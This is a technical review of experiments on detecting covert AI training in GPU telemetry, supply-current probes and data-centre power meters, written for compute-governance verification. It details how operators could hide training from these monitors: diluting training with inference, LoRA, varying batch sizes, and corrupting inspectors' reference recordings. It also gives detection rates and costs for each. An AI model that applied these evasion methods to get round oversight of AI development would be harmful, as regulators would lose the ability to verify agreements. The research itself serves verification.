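Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to become more important as evaders learn to disguise other features, because training takes more energy per token than inference, and an operator can only spread that extra energy out or train less.

This does limit how much training an operator can do. If a chip uses energy *E*, and each operation takes at least *e* joules, the chip can train a model with *N* weights on at most

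$$T_{\text{max}} = \frac{E}{6Ne}$$

tokens. In the earlier example, 600 watts for 30 seconds is 18,000 joules. At one picojoule per operation, that is enough to train the model with 7 billion weights on about 430,000 tokens, or to run inference on 1.3 million. The reading tells the verifier how much training could have taken place, but not whether any did.

Dilution also shrinks the difference in energy per token. If a fraction *f* of the tokens go to training and the rest to inference, the average arithmetic per token is

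$$(1-f)\,2N + f\,6N = 2N(1+2f).$$

If a tenth of the tokens are used for training, the chip does 20% more computation than it would for inference alone. LoRA roughly halves the increase, to 10%, because the chip no longer has to calculate derivatives for most of the weights. A chatbot's normal variation in load could easily hide an increase of that size.

The detector's design is also hard to reconcile with the argument. Rahman and Tajdari list cumulative energy among the features that an evader can't suppress without giving up training. But over a 30-second window with one reading a second, cumulative energy is just 30 times the mean power, which the second forest doesn't receive. If the forest does receive cumulative energy, it effectively receives the absolute power level, which an operator can manipulate. If it doesn't, it distinguishes training from inference by patterns over time rather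 than by how much energy training needs.

Inference usually draws less power than training, and Rahman and Tajdari cite measurements from Microsoft's data centres that show this. But power draw also varies widely within inference. Kimpson and colleagues note that processing prompts draws more power than generating text. A service that summarises long documents could therefore have a very different power profile from one that writes long answers to short questions.

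Energy readings proved more revealing when Rahman and Tajdari compared two of them. On a desktop computer, they ran 49 workloads while a smart plug measured the power of the whole machine. For undisguised work, the two sources agreed fairly well:

$$P_{\text{wall}} \approx 0.97\,P_{\text{GPU}} + 76\ \text{watts}.$$

Excluding the GPU, the computer drew about 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work. Four of the disguises raised this to 180 to 230 watts by keeping the main processor busy. The GPU's counters didn't record the increase, but a power meter at the wall socket could reveal the disguise even if the GPU looked normal.

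### Inference with the same arithmetic as training

Another way to tell training from inference might be to look at the balance between arithmetic and memory traffic. Engineers call this arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. It determines what limits the chip's speed:

$$\text{operations per second} \le \min(\text{peak rate},\ \text{intensity} \times \text{memory bandwidth}).$$

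An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and read 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second from memory, so it must do roughly 300 operations per byte read to keep its arithmetic units fully busy. Generating one token for one user with an *N*-parameter model takes 2*N* operations and reads 2*N* bytes of weights, or one operation per byte. Training does many more operations per byte because it processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights.

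A lot of inference also has high arithmetic intensity, which makes it harder to tell from training. When a chip processes a 1,000-token prompt, it uses each weight for all 1,000 tokens, so the intensity is around 1,000 if the weights account for most of the memory traffic.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded the range of intensities that training produced on an H100 and found that 101 of 286 non-training configurations (35.3%) fell within it. Image classifiers entered the range when they processed many pictures at once, and some newer image models did so with a single picture. Language models matched training almost exactly when processing prompts. They stayed outside the range when generating text, because the chip has to keep rereading the stored context of each conversation.

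Rahman and Tajdari deliberately searched for difficult cases, and a real service would have a different mixture, so the 35.3% is not a false-alarm rate. Still, a single threshold on arithmetic intensity is clearly not enough. NVML doesn't report arithmetic intensity, so the detector has to approximate it from mean power and utilisation. To separate prompt processing from training, the detector needs to capture whether a generated answer or a backward pass comes next.

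### From eight GPUs to a data centre

The largest experiments used eight GPUs in one machine and trained models of up to 70 billion weights. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips across many machines. Rahman and Tajdari expect training on that scale to be at least as distinctive because of the communication it requires. This is plausible but untested. The experiments also used only NVIDIA chips released since 2020, so the results don't cover Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium or Huawei's chips.

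The range of permitted work was narrow too. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not include inference for many simultaneous users, which is what the chatbot in the hall of 1,000 GPUs would be doing. The false-alarm rate for that chatbot could be well above or below 3.06%. None of their training categories specifically covers reinforcement learning, which involves so much inference that it might resemble one of the diluted strategies even when nobody is trying to hide it.

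All the disguises operated at the level of PyTorch, a standard software library for building and running AI models. An operator with skilled engineers could control the chip's activity much more finely by rewriting the low-level programs that run on it. Rahman and Tajdari did not test this.

The results also depend on nobody having falsified the readings. On the research fundraising site Manifund, Rahman acknowledges that an evader could insert false ones by exploiting weaknesses in NVIDIA's software or the operating system. For cases where neither the host nor the GPU can be trusted, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores inferring activity instead from how long test computations and memory accesses take. Rahman's follow-up project would add sensors outside the GPU, including microphones, a thermal camera and a coil that measures current.

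## Measuring a GPU's supply current from outside

Gargiulo and Kulp point out that a better classifier doesn't help if the operator replays counter readings from earlier chatbot work while the chips are training. Two experiments, published in September and November 2026, measured the current in the GPU's power cables, a reading that doesn't pass through the operator's machines.

### A coil around the cable

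The loop of a Rogowski coil is itself a long, thin winding of wire. When the current in the cable it surrounds changes, so does the magnetic field, and this induces a voltage in the coil:

$$E = M\,\frac{dI}{dt}.$$

Here *I* is the current and *M* depends on the shape of the coil. A circuit adds up the voltage over time to recover the changes in current. The end of the wire runs back through the middle of the winding, which cancels the effect of currents outside the loop, such as those in a neighbouring cable. According to IEEE's *Rogowski Coils (rcs)*, a flexible coil can go around a conductor without interrupting the circuit, so an inspector could fit one to a running server.

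A steady current induces no voltage in the probe used in both experiments, which responds only to fluctuations faster than about 34 cycles a second. The probe therefore can't directly show whether a GPU is steadily drawing 300 watts or 600. It records the ripple in the current. The size of the ripple, called the envelope, changes with the work the chip is doing, so slower patterns remain visible. If the ripple is large for the first three seconds of each training step and small for the fourth, the envelope repeats every four seconds.

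The verifier's equipment needs no data connection to the operator's machines, so the operator can falsify its readings only by physically tampering with it. Kimpson and colleagues suggest fitting such sensors to existing data centres and securing them physically. Gargiulo and Kulp think this would probably require the regulator to monitor the site continuously.

Both experiments measured the auxiliary power cables, which carry most of a GPU's supply, so the probe didn't capture the current that the GPU draws through the slot connecting it to its host.

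### The quiet moment in a training step

Gargiulo and Kulp fitted the probe to an NVIDIA H200 and made five-second recordings at about 10 million readings a second. Each recording contains about 50 million readings of one quantity, the supply current. The counter-based detector would receive 45 numbers in the same time, covering nine quantities.

They recorded 17 families of open language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, ten times in each of four kinds of work: inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and training that processes several batches before each update. Another 250 recordings covered 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip, for a total of 930.

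The inference recordings covered only prompt processing, the phase of inference most like training, with the same batch size as training. This makes inference harder to tell apart from training, but the recordings leave out text generation, which takes up much of a real chatbot's time.

Like the counter-based detector, this one used two random forests in sequence. Of their 30 features, 22 describe how the signal is spread across frequencies and eight describe its envelope. None depends on the signal's absolute size. The detector was 97% accurate on model families it had not been trained on, whereas always answering "training" would score 55%. Reducing the sampling rate by a factor of 256 lowered accuracy only to about 95%, so a verifier could use a much slower recorder.

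The optimiser update was the clearest sign of training. The forward and backward passes consist mainly of multiplying large matrices, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. The update needs only a few operations per weight, but the chip has to fetch each weight, its gradient and the optimiser's running averages from memory, then write most of them back. For the earlier model with 7 billion weights, this means moving roughly 200 gigabytes. The arithmetic units spend most of this time waiting, so the ripple shrinks and shifts towards lower frequencies, and the update appears in the recording as a short, quiet dip. Inference has no such dip because it never changes the weights.

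### Four disguises and one added rule

Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training disguised as inference, ten for each model under each of four strategies. The first strategy split the optimiser update into pieces with inference in between, the second slowed the training down, the third mixed training steps with decoy inference, and the fourth did the same with LoRA training. The table compares a detector trained only on the ordinary recordings with one also trained on recordings of the three strategies not being tested.

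| Disguise | Detection before hardening | Detection when held out |
|---|---|---|
| Update split into pieces | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% |
| Dilution with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| Diluted LoRA, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the average over the 17 model families. The interval for diluted LoRA is wide, presumably because the disguise hid some models much better than others. The detector had seen all 17 families before, so these tests involve a new disguise on a familiar model.

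Diluted LoRA was also the hardest family for the counter-based detector. In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, the update took up only about 1% of the five seconds, and the forests' features summarise the whole recording, so such a short event barely affects them. The added rule instead looks for the single quietest moment. It averages the envelope over 20 milliseconds at a time and compares the lowest average with the typical level:

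$$\text{depth} = 1 - \frac{\text{lowest 20-millisecond average}}{\text{median of the envelope}}.$$

If the ripple is normally 10 amps and falls to 3.2 amps during the update, the depth is 0.68, which is about the median for diluted LoRA. A chip that briefly goes idle also produces a deep dip, but its remaining signal is mostly high-frequency noise. The rule therefore changes the label from inference to training only if the dip is deep enough and the signal during the dip is concentrated at low frequencies. Mixing in more inference doesn't make the dip shallower, though it would dilute an average.

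The 98% came from an easier test than the other held-out figures, because Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule specifically to catch diluted LoRA, even though the forests had no examples of it. They also set the rule's threshold so that it added no false alarms on their existing recordings. On recordings that hadn't helped set the threshold, the rule raised the false-alarm rate by between 0.6 and 2.5 percentage points, and the largest increase was for the detector that reached 98%. A GPU produces 17,280 five-second windows a day, so an increase of 2.5 points would mean about 430 more false alarms a day unless the verifier combined several windows before acting.

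Every training recording also contained at least one complete update, but a recording of a real run might not. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that Meta took about 6.2 seconds per training step for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model. At that pace, about a fifth of five-second windows would miss the update entirely. The verifier could use longer windows, but the operator could then update the weights less often. Updating very rarely does make training less efficient.

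The throughput losses of 28% to 69% that Gargiulo and Kulp report come from four of the models. Diluted LoRA reduced throughput by 69% on a model with 4 billion weights but by only 34% on one with 21 billion. Disguises may therefore slow larger models less, although the larger model also had a different architecture that uses only part of the model for each token. These figures measure training tokens per second and leave out any harm to learning, which could be substantial for LoRA.

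### Checking against the declared work

A detector that learns what training looks like depends on the verifier anticipating how an operator might disguise it. Scher and Thiergart proposed a signature check instead. Inspectors get temporary access to the operator's code, watch the permitted work run, and record its power use or other measurements. They then need no further access to the code as long as later measurements match the recordings.

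Scher and Thiergart expected an ordinary classifier to be fairly easy to fool. If training normally uses 40% of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20%, an operator could disguise training as inference by halving its utilisation, though the run would take twice as long. A signature check is much more restrictive because the hidden training has to resemble a particular workload, such as a named model running on a certain number of chips.

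Kimpson tested a signature check on supply current and found no earlier experiment that had done this with a signal measured outside the chip. The test used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, sampled about 200,000 times a second. The declared activities were generating text with a small language model, processing prompts with the same model, and idling. The prohibited activity was training, either undisguised or disguised in one of five ways: alternating it with inference, running it alongside inference on the same GPU, making the step timing irregular, adding padding, or lowering the power limit.

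The check uses an isolation forest, which needs recordings only of declared work. Kimpson reduced each five-second window to 25 features, similar to Gargiulo and Kulp's. Each of the forest's 500 trees picks a feature at random, such as the strength of the rhythm, and divides the windows at a random value. It then divides each group again in the same way, and continues until the windows are separated from one another or the tree reaches a size limit. A typical window sits in a crowd and takes many cuts to isolate. An unusual one soon ends up alone. The forest turns this into a score:

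$$s(x) = 2^{-h(x)/c},$$

where *h*(*x*) is the average number of cuts needed to isolate window *x*, and *c* is the number expected on average, about 10.2 with the settings Kimpson used. A window that takes 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and a window that takes fewer scores closer to one.

To set the threshold, Kimpson recorded text generation and an idle chip on a separate day. The check flags any window that scores higher than 95% of the windows in those recordings. The threshold was 0.629, or about 6.9 cuts.

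With this threshold, the check flagged every window in which training ran alongside inference, and at least 99.9% of the training windows under each of the other disguises. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of text-generation windows and 0.1% of idle windows. Both rates were far below the 5% the threshold was set to allow, mainly because the idle recordings used to set it were unusually noisy. Kimpson had measured the per-window detection rates on development recordings before scoring the test day, so only the false-alarm rates and the continuous-monitoring results come from new data.

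### From flagged windows to an alarm

For continuous monitoring, Kimpson scored a new five-second window every second. The alarm started when three of five consecutive windows were flagged and ended after five in a row were not flagged.

If each window had an independent probability *p* of a false flag, the chance of at least three in five would be

$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5.$$

At *p* = 5%, this is 0.12%, and at *p* = 0.1% it is about one in 100 million. But successive windows share four of their five seconds, so a one-second disturbance can affect five windows and set off an alarm by itself. This overlap seems to matter in the idle recordings, where Kimpson observed one false alarm in 8.35 hours at a false-flag rate of 0.1%, while the formula predicts far less than one.

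The test day included 188 complete episodes in which training alternated with inference, lasting between 5.1 seconds and four minutes. The monitor detected all of them. An alarm was already active when training started in 47 episodes, and the monitor raised a new alarm in the other 141. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, which is close to the shortest possible with one new window per second and a rule that requires three flags. The monitor must therefore often have flagged windows that contained only a second or so of training.

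The detection results barely changed with other rules. The monitor still caught all 188 episodes when Kimpson varied the number of flagged windows required from two in three to five in five, and when the share of declared windows above the threshold varied from 1% to 10%. But all the episodes used the same kind of disguise, and none ran training alongside inference, the disguise that came closest to passing as declared work.

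The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated text for only 28 and a half minutes. The monitor raised no alarms during text generation, but that result is consistent with a true rate as high as 6.3 an hour. At that rate, monitoring 1,000 GPUs that generate text all day would produce about 150,000 false alarms. The real rate may be far lower, but measuring it would require much longer recordings of a busy chatbot.

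### Why noise is a poor disguise here

To hide training from an ordinary classifier, an operator only has to add noise that makes the training harder to recognise. A signature check compares the measurement with recordings of the declared work, so added noise will usually make the match worse unless the declared work was equally irregular.

The signature check flagged at least 99.9% of training windows with irregular step timing, the closest thing to added noise in either experiment. Kimpson also trained a classifier on labelled examples from the same GPU, leaving out each disguise in turn. The classifier caught every window of the other disguises, but only 76% of windows in the worst run with irregular timing. Random variation therefore gave some protection against the classifier, which was trained to detect training, but almost none against the signature check, which tested for departures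 from the declaration.

This advantage depends on a rule that operators must declare all their work. If the rule banned only training, an operator could lawfully run irregular computation on a chip, and an alarm would be much weaker evidence of a violation. When the GPU ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, the classifier raised no alarms, while Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, which is the correct result if all work must be declared.

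An operator could respond by declaring work that is already irregular. If the recordings covered a very wide range of behaviour, hidden training might fall within it. Inspectors would therefore need to limit how varied a declared workload could be, or require the operator to split it into narrower ones. Kimpson didn't test this.

Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's forest classifiers from their published recordings and tested them on new recordings from a different machine. The forest trained without disguised workloads flagged 2.4% of prompt processing as training, but it missed all the training in one run where it took place alongside inference. The hardened forest caught that run but also labelled every window of prompt processing as training. Hardening can therefore improve detection by making the detector more likely to flag permitted work. Held-out detection rates alone don't show this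 risk. The comparison is inexact because Kimpson's rebuilt detector was 91% accurate on Gargiulo and Kulp's ordinary recordings, compared with 97% for the original.

### When the recordings are wrong

A signature check depends on the reference recordings used to build the forest and those used to set the threshold. Inspectors make these recordings on the operator's chips, so they might miss something, or the operator might deliberately mislead them.

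Kimpson tested leaving declared work out of the reference. When neither part of the reference included prompt processing or idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time on the test day. That made the monitor useless, but Kimpson calls this a loud failure because the inspectors would notice it and could correct the reference.

Kimpson again built the forest only from recordings of text generation, but this time included idle recordings when setting the threshold. Because the forest was built without idle recordings, it gave the idle windows very high scores, which raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786. Every window in which training ran alongside inference scored below the new threshold, so the detector flagged none of them.

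| Work used to build the forest | Work used to set the threshold | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, prompts, idle | Text, idle | All 188 episodes detected | One alarm, while idle |
| Text | Text | 164 of 188 episodes began with an alarm already on | Almost constant alarm while idle |
| Text | Text, idle | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |

The last case can happen without anyone cheating. An inspector could record text generation on one visit, add idle time to the threshold recordings on the next, and end up with a monitor that never raises an alarm, which would look like good news.

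An operator could also train while the inspectors record the reference. This would easily corrupt the threshold, which depends on the highest-scoring 5% of the recordings. Kimpson set the threshold from 340 windows, so about 17 lay above it. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training filled the top 5% with training and raised the threshold, so the check no longer detected the run that most resembled declared work.

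If the recordings used to build the forest include training, a new training window no longer stands out and takes more cuts to isolate. When training made up 7% of these recordings, the check missed all the full fine-tuning in a separate run. It still caught all the LoRA fine-tuning, which suggests that an operator would need to include the kind of training it wanted to hide. The run that was hardest to detect without corruption was less affected, and its median detection fell to zero only when training made up 60% of the recordings. None of these changes produced additional alarms on declared work.

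An honest reference can also become outdated. Kimpson built small references from about four minutes of text generation on a single day. On average, they flagged 29% of the same work on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the recording they came from. The main reference, which combined several days, flagged only five of 850 windows of text generation. The experiment lasted only five days, though, so it doesn't show how the current changes over months as the hardware ages, the weather changes and the operator updates its software.

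### Witnessed recordings and positive controls

Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings under conditions that prevent the operator from training. The inspectors need to verify that the chip is running the declared code, which is harder than watching a screen in the data centre. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that inspectors could struggle to confirm they are seeing the true code. They suggest that inspectors with access to the code might have to live on site and limit contact with their home country to avoid leaking the operator's secrets.

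Kimpson compares the problem to nuclear warhead verification, where inspectors may test whether a warhead matches a template. If the owner supplies a fake template, fake warheads will pass the test.

According to Kimpson, Baker and colleagues propose making the recordings on the verifier's own hardware instead. The operator could not then corrupt them, but the signatures would have to match those of a different chip. This could be difficult, given the variation between days on a single GPU, although a reference combining many chips and days might work better.

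Even a witnessed reference can be incomplete, so inspectors also need to test the finished monitor. One way is a positive control, in which they run work that should raise an alarm. With the complete reference, the monitor flagged 100% of ordinary training windows. The silent monitor in the table flagged 0.17%, so a single control run would have exposed it.

However, a control that is easy to detect can give false confidence. With 18 training windows among the recordings that set the threshold, the check still flagged more than 99.6% of ordinary training but missed all of the best-hidden run. Inspectors therefore need to test the check with controls nearly as well hidden as the training they worry about. Needing such examples reduces one of the method's main advantages, that the verifier can build the check without any examples of hidden training. Inspectors should also test it on declared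 work left out of the reference recordings, because it can wrongly flag permitted work.

### A narrow gap on one GPU

Even with a complete reference, the margin between hidden training and declared work was small. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while ordinary training, non-AI work and training alongside inference scored between 0.66 and 0.71. In the run closest to the declared work, training and inference ran together and neither program paused for the other. Its lowest window scored 0.658, equivalent to about 6.2 cuts, compared with 6.9 at the threshold. Kimpson estimated that different calibration windows could have raised the threshold to as high as 0.641, only 0.017 below that window.

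The idle recordings also make the threshold uncertain. The recorder had no filter to remove frequencies too high for it to represent, and these show up as false lower frequencies, much as a short training step can appear as a slower rhythm in once-a-second readings. This hardly affected the training recordings, but in the idle ones the false part of the signal could have been up to 13 times as large as the real part. Kimpson didn't test whether a different recorder would have changed the result.

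The declared workload was also far simpler than a commercial service. Kimpson used one model on one GPU. The model had 168 million weights, roughly a hundredth the size of the larger models Gargiulo and Kulp tested. A company might run dozens of models on the same chips, with demand that changes from hour to hour, and inspectors would have to record all of that work. A broader reference might make unauthorised training harder to detect. Neither experiment tested training spread over several GPUs. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the world has a few million high-performance AI chips, and that producing enough sensors to monitor them could take from many months to a couple of years.

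Kimpson didn't test diluted LoRA, and none of the disguises adapted to the detector. A determined operator could buy the same probe, record its own declared work, build a similar isolation forest, and adjust the hidden training until the score fell below its estimate of the threshold. The counter-based detector did much worse against disguises designed with full knowledge of it, and a similar decline could close the signature check's gap of 0.017. Kimpson also didn't measure how much the disguises slowed training, so it isn't clear how much speed an operator would have to give up to close that gap.

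## Finding training in a data centre's power draw

A verifier needs at least one Rogowski coil for each GPU it monitors, but a single meter on the building's supply covers every chip inside. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, published in October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues tested whether such a meter could reveal that an operator was running training instead of the inference it had declared. They also estimated how much the operator would lose by making the run's timing irregular to hide it. This is the most direct test so far of whether noise can hide training. However, all the power recordings were simulated, because the researchers had no large facility to measure and companies keep their measurements confidential.

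### Why training has a rhythm

GPUs that train a model together work in lockstep. Each calculates gradients from its own share of the data, and all must combine their results before any can begin the next step. They draw close to full power while calculating and much less while communicating. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) includes power readings from a large training job on racks of NVIDIA H100s. The swings were strongest between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second.

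Working in lockstep also makes training visible from outside the building. If the power of each chip varies by 100 watts and 1,000 chips rise and fall together, the total varies by 100 kilowatts. If they vary independently, most of the changes cancel out and the total varies by only about √1,000 × 100 watts, or 3.2 kilowatts. On a single A100, which has no other chips to wait for, Kimpson and colleagues measured a rhythm of only a few watts in a total of about 370.

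A chatbot also works in steps, one for each token it generates, but these steps don't produce a steady rhythm in the power draw. The software adds and removes users' requests at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing. New prompts arrive at irregular times and cause short bursts of higher power. Groups of GPUs serving different users also don't need to wait for one another. The power therefore fluctuates over a broad range of frequencies, with no dominant one.

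Measurements of individual GPUs fit this description. The review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) shows repeated drops in power during training and irregular bursts during inference. The dataset *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) contains further recordings, including fine-tuning on four H100s and inference on one. Neither shows what a meter would record for a whole facility.

### The simulated data centre

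The training half of the simulation comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which studies whether AI data centres could destabilise the grid. In its model, each training run repeats its step between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second. Ko and Zhu chose this range because grid monitoring had linked AI data centres to oscillations near one cycle per second. The GPUs calculate for 55% to 80% of each step, and their power falls by about 30% for the rest. The length of a step varies randomly by about 10%.

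Kimpson and colleagues added a slow drift in the rhythm because, in real runs, an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow all the other chips for tens of seconds to hours.

The researchers had to build the inference half themselves, and they haven't checked it against measurements. They deliberately made it noisy. The simulated chatbot's power draw fluctuates more than training's does across the frequencies the detector searches, but it has no sharp peak there.

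One main job accounts for 90% of the facility's peak computing power. This job is inference if the operator is honest and training if the operator is cheating. In both cases, four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the other 10%, so the detector has to recognise a large training run among smaller ones, whose power draw also has faint rhythms.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

The simplest way to find a rhythm is to calculate a recording's frequency spectrum and look for one tall peak. When the rhythm was steady, this test detected 98% of five-minute training windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Detection fell to 59% when the rhythm's frequency typically varied by 0.1 cycles per second, because the test divides the spectrum into bins only about 0.02 cycles per second wide and the rhythm's power was spread over several of them. When the frequency typically varied by 0.4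 cycles per second, detection fell to 23%.

Kimpson and colleagues instead borrowed a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to follow faint tones that change pitch. The method first cuts the five-minute recording into 36 overlapping 16-second frames and calculates a spectrum for each. Together, the spectra form a spectrogram, a grid showing how strong each frequency was at each time. The detector uses 23 frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, spaced 0.0625 apart.

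It then compares each bin with the other bins in the same frame:

$$L_{kj} = \ln\frac{S_{kj}}{\tilde{S}_j}.$$

Here *S<sub>kj</sub>* is the power in bin *k* of frame *j*, and the denominator is the median power of all the bins in that frame. A bin with 20 times the median power gets a contrast of about 3. If the whole facility gets busier and the power in every bin doubles, the contrasts stay the same.

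Finally, the detector looks for the best path through the grid, taking one bin from each frame. A path earns the contrast of every bin it visits and loses one point for every bin it moves up or down between frames:

$$V = \frac{1}{N}\max_{k_1,\dots,k_N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_{k_j j} - \sum_{j=2}^{N}\left|k_j - k_{j-1}\right|\right].$$

*N* is the number of frames. The following example has three frames and three neighbouring bins, with a rhythm that speeds up slightly from one frame to the next:

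| Cycles per second | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8750 | **3.0** | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.9375 | 0.4 | **2.8** | 0.6 |
| 1.0000 | 0.1 | 0.3 | **2.9** |

The path through the bright bins totals 3.0 + 2.8 + 2.9 = 8.7 points. Subtracting two points for its two moves and dividing by its three bins gives 6.7 / 3, or about 2.2. The best path that stays at one frequency is the middle row, which totals 0.4 + 2.8 + 0.6 = 3.8 points and scores about 1.3. The tracker has therefore followed a drifting signal whose power a fixed-frequency test would have spread across several frequencies.

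Inference also produces bright bins, but they are scattered. If the three bright bins were at 0.5, 1.25 and 0.5 cycles per second, each move would subtract 12 points from the path's score. The best path would then miss most of the bright bins and get a low score.

A full window has about 10^49 possible paths, far too many to try. The tracker uses the Viterbi algorithm, which works through the frames in order and keeps only the best path to each bin. It can discard the others because any longer path through that bin scores at least as well if it starts with the best one.

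Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold at a score of about 0.91 so that 1% of simulated honest windows would exceed it. The tracker then caught every training window when the rhythm's frequency varied by up to 0.4 cycles per second, and 96% when it varied by 1.5. A test that was given the typical spectra of both workloads, which no real verifier would have, caught every training window. Five minutes of simulated power data therefore contain enough information to distinguish the two workloads, at least when the operator isn't trying to hide the training.

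### How fast the meter has to be

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second removes most of a rhythm that repeats every second, and in the simulations it cut detection to 32%. Taking only one reading a second cut detection to 33%, so the NVML counters that Rahman and Tajdari used would be too slow for this method.

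Two readings a second are enough only because rhythms above one cycle per second appear in the simulated meter's data as false slower ones, which the tracker can still follow. A meter with a filter that prevents this would need about 3.4 readings a second.

Many utilities already own suitable instruments called phasor measurement units, which monitor the grid and typically report 30 or 60 times a second. According to NASPI, a North American forum on grid measurement, utilities have widely deployed them to detect oscillations between about 0.1 and 2 cycles per second.

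The equipment between the chips and the meter might weaken the rhythm. In the simulations, removing half of the signal in a band around one cycle per second made almost no difference to detection, but removing 90% or more cut detection to between 45% and 63%. Ordinary power supplies are unlikely to remove that much. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, power supplies limit how fast a facility's power can change to roughly 50 milliseconds, which is still fast enough to preserve a one-second rhythm. A battery large enough to flatten the load could remove the rhythm.

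### Eight ways to hide the rhythm

In the hiding tests, the operator knows the detector, its threshold and the meter's specification, but can't tamper with the meter. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight strategies at several strengths each. The table gives the largest share of five-minute windows that each strategy hid from the tracker. The overhead figures come from running four of the strategies on a single A100 and from separate training experiments.

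| What the operator does | Most windows hidden | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inserts random idle time between steps | 24% | 159% more time per token |
| Makes the pace wander | 3% | 356% more time per token at one strength |
| Varies the amount of work in each step | 55–73% | No extra time per token, but 93–267% more data |
| Makes the start of each step slip | 0% | Not measured |
| Moves the rhythm within the searched range | 0% | Not measured |
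| Smooths the change between high and low power | 0% | Not measured |
| Fills the quiet phases with extra work | 0% | Upper limits only |
| Mixes the run with other jobs | 0% | Not measured |

Random idle time is the purest form of noise in the table, but it hides little training for the delay it adds. A 30-day training run would take 78 days, and the tracker would still catch 76% of windows. Adding more idle time was worse for the operator, as the tracker caught 88% of windows at an overhead of 375%.

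Varying the work hides training much better than adding idle time, probably because it changes the length of the calculation itself, while idle time changes only the gaps between otherwise identical steps. But the variation had to be extreme, as milder versions of the first form tested hid at most 5% of windows.

The result depended heavily on the choice of detector. Varying the work hid 88% of windows from the better of two fixed-frequency tests, again without slowing the chips. A verifier who used only those tests might conclude that timing noise defeats power monitoring with no loss of speed.

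Some of the zeros in the table are less reassuring than they look. To simulate mixing, Kimpson and colleagues reduced the main run's share of the power and gave the rest to smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, whose power draw has its own rhythms. An operator would be more likely to mix the run with inference, the method that worked best against the detectors inside and next to the GPU. In a separate test, unrelated work made up half of the load and several classifiers still detected the training in every window, but they might miss training that made up a smaller share.

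Filling the quiet phases may have failed for a similar reason. Once the main run's power is nearly flat, the faint rhythms of the small training jobs stand out, because there is no chatbot with a noisy power draw to hide them. Filling the quiet phases might work better in a facility without small training jobs.

### Why uneven steps waste data

The price of varying the work is that the model learns less from the same data. A gradient calculated from a small batch of examples gives only a noisy estimate of the best direction in which to change the weights. Adding examples improves the estimate, but with diminishing returns. In a formula that researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018, a batch of *B* examples makes the following fraction of the progress that an unlimited batch would make:

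$$h(B) = \frac{B}{B + B_{\text{noise}}}.$$

*B*<sub>noise</sub> is called the gradient noise scale. It is the batch size at which an update makes half of the possible progress.

Suppose the noise scale is 100 examples. An ordinary step of 100 examples makes 0.5 units of progress, so two steps make 1.0. An operator who alternates between 20 and 180 examples uses the same amount of data, but the two steps make only 0.17 and 0.64 units, or 0.81 in total, so the operator needs about 24% more data to make the same progress. Each example contributes more in the small step, but most of the data goes into the large step, where the extra examples add little.

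Kimpson and colleagues measured the effect by training a language model with 30 million weights on 400 million tokens, using two versions of the strategy. The first version hid 55% of windows, but it also made the average step about three times as large, so the model received about a third as many updates per token. The model needed 267% more data to reach the same loss (the standard measure of prediction error), whereas the formula had predicted 163% more.

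The second version kept the average amount of work per step unchanged. It hid more windows than the first (73%) and needed less additional data (93% more than normal training). Adjusting the learning rate and other training settings to suit the irregular steps reduced the additional data to 81%, so a 30-day run would take about 54 days.

This is a large slowdown, though a determined operator might accept it. It is within the range that Gargiulo and Kulp measured for their disguises on an H200.

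It is uncertain whether the overhead would be similar for a large model, because it depends on how the ordinary batch size compares with the noise scale. For the first version, the formula predicts an overhead of 184% if the two are equal, but 53% if the noise scale is 16 times the batch size, because even fairly large steps then still gain from additional examples. However, developers of large models have a reason to avoid such small batches, since larger ones let more GPUs share the work of each step.

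### Accumulating evidence over a day

A day contains 288 five-minute windows. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, an honest facility would set off about three alarms a day, so a verifier needs a rule for combining the results from different windows.

Kimpson and colleagues first compare the score of each window with those of 5,000 simulated honest windows:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of honest windows with an equal or higher score}}{5{,}001}.$$

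A small *p* means that few honest windows look so much like training. They then convert *p* into an e-value, a measure of evidence that can be multiplied from one window to the next:

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}.$$

If only 1% of honest windows score as high, *e* is 5, and if half do, *e* is about 0.7. The verifier multiplies the e-values together as they come in and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. Five windows in a row with *p* = 0.01 would trigger it, because 5^5 is 3,125. The fastest possible alarm takes two windows, or ten minutes.

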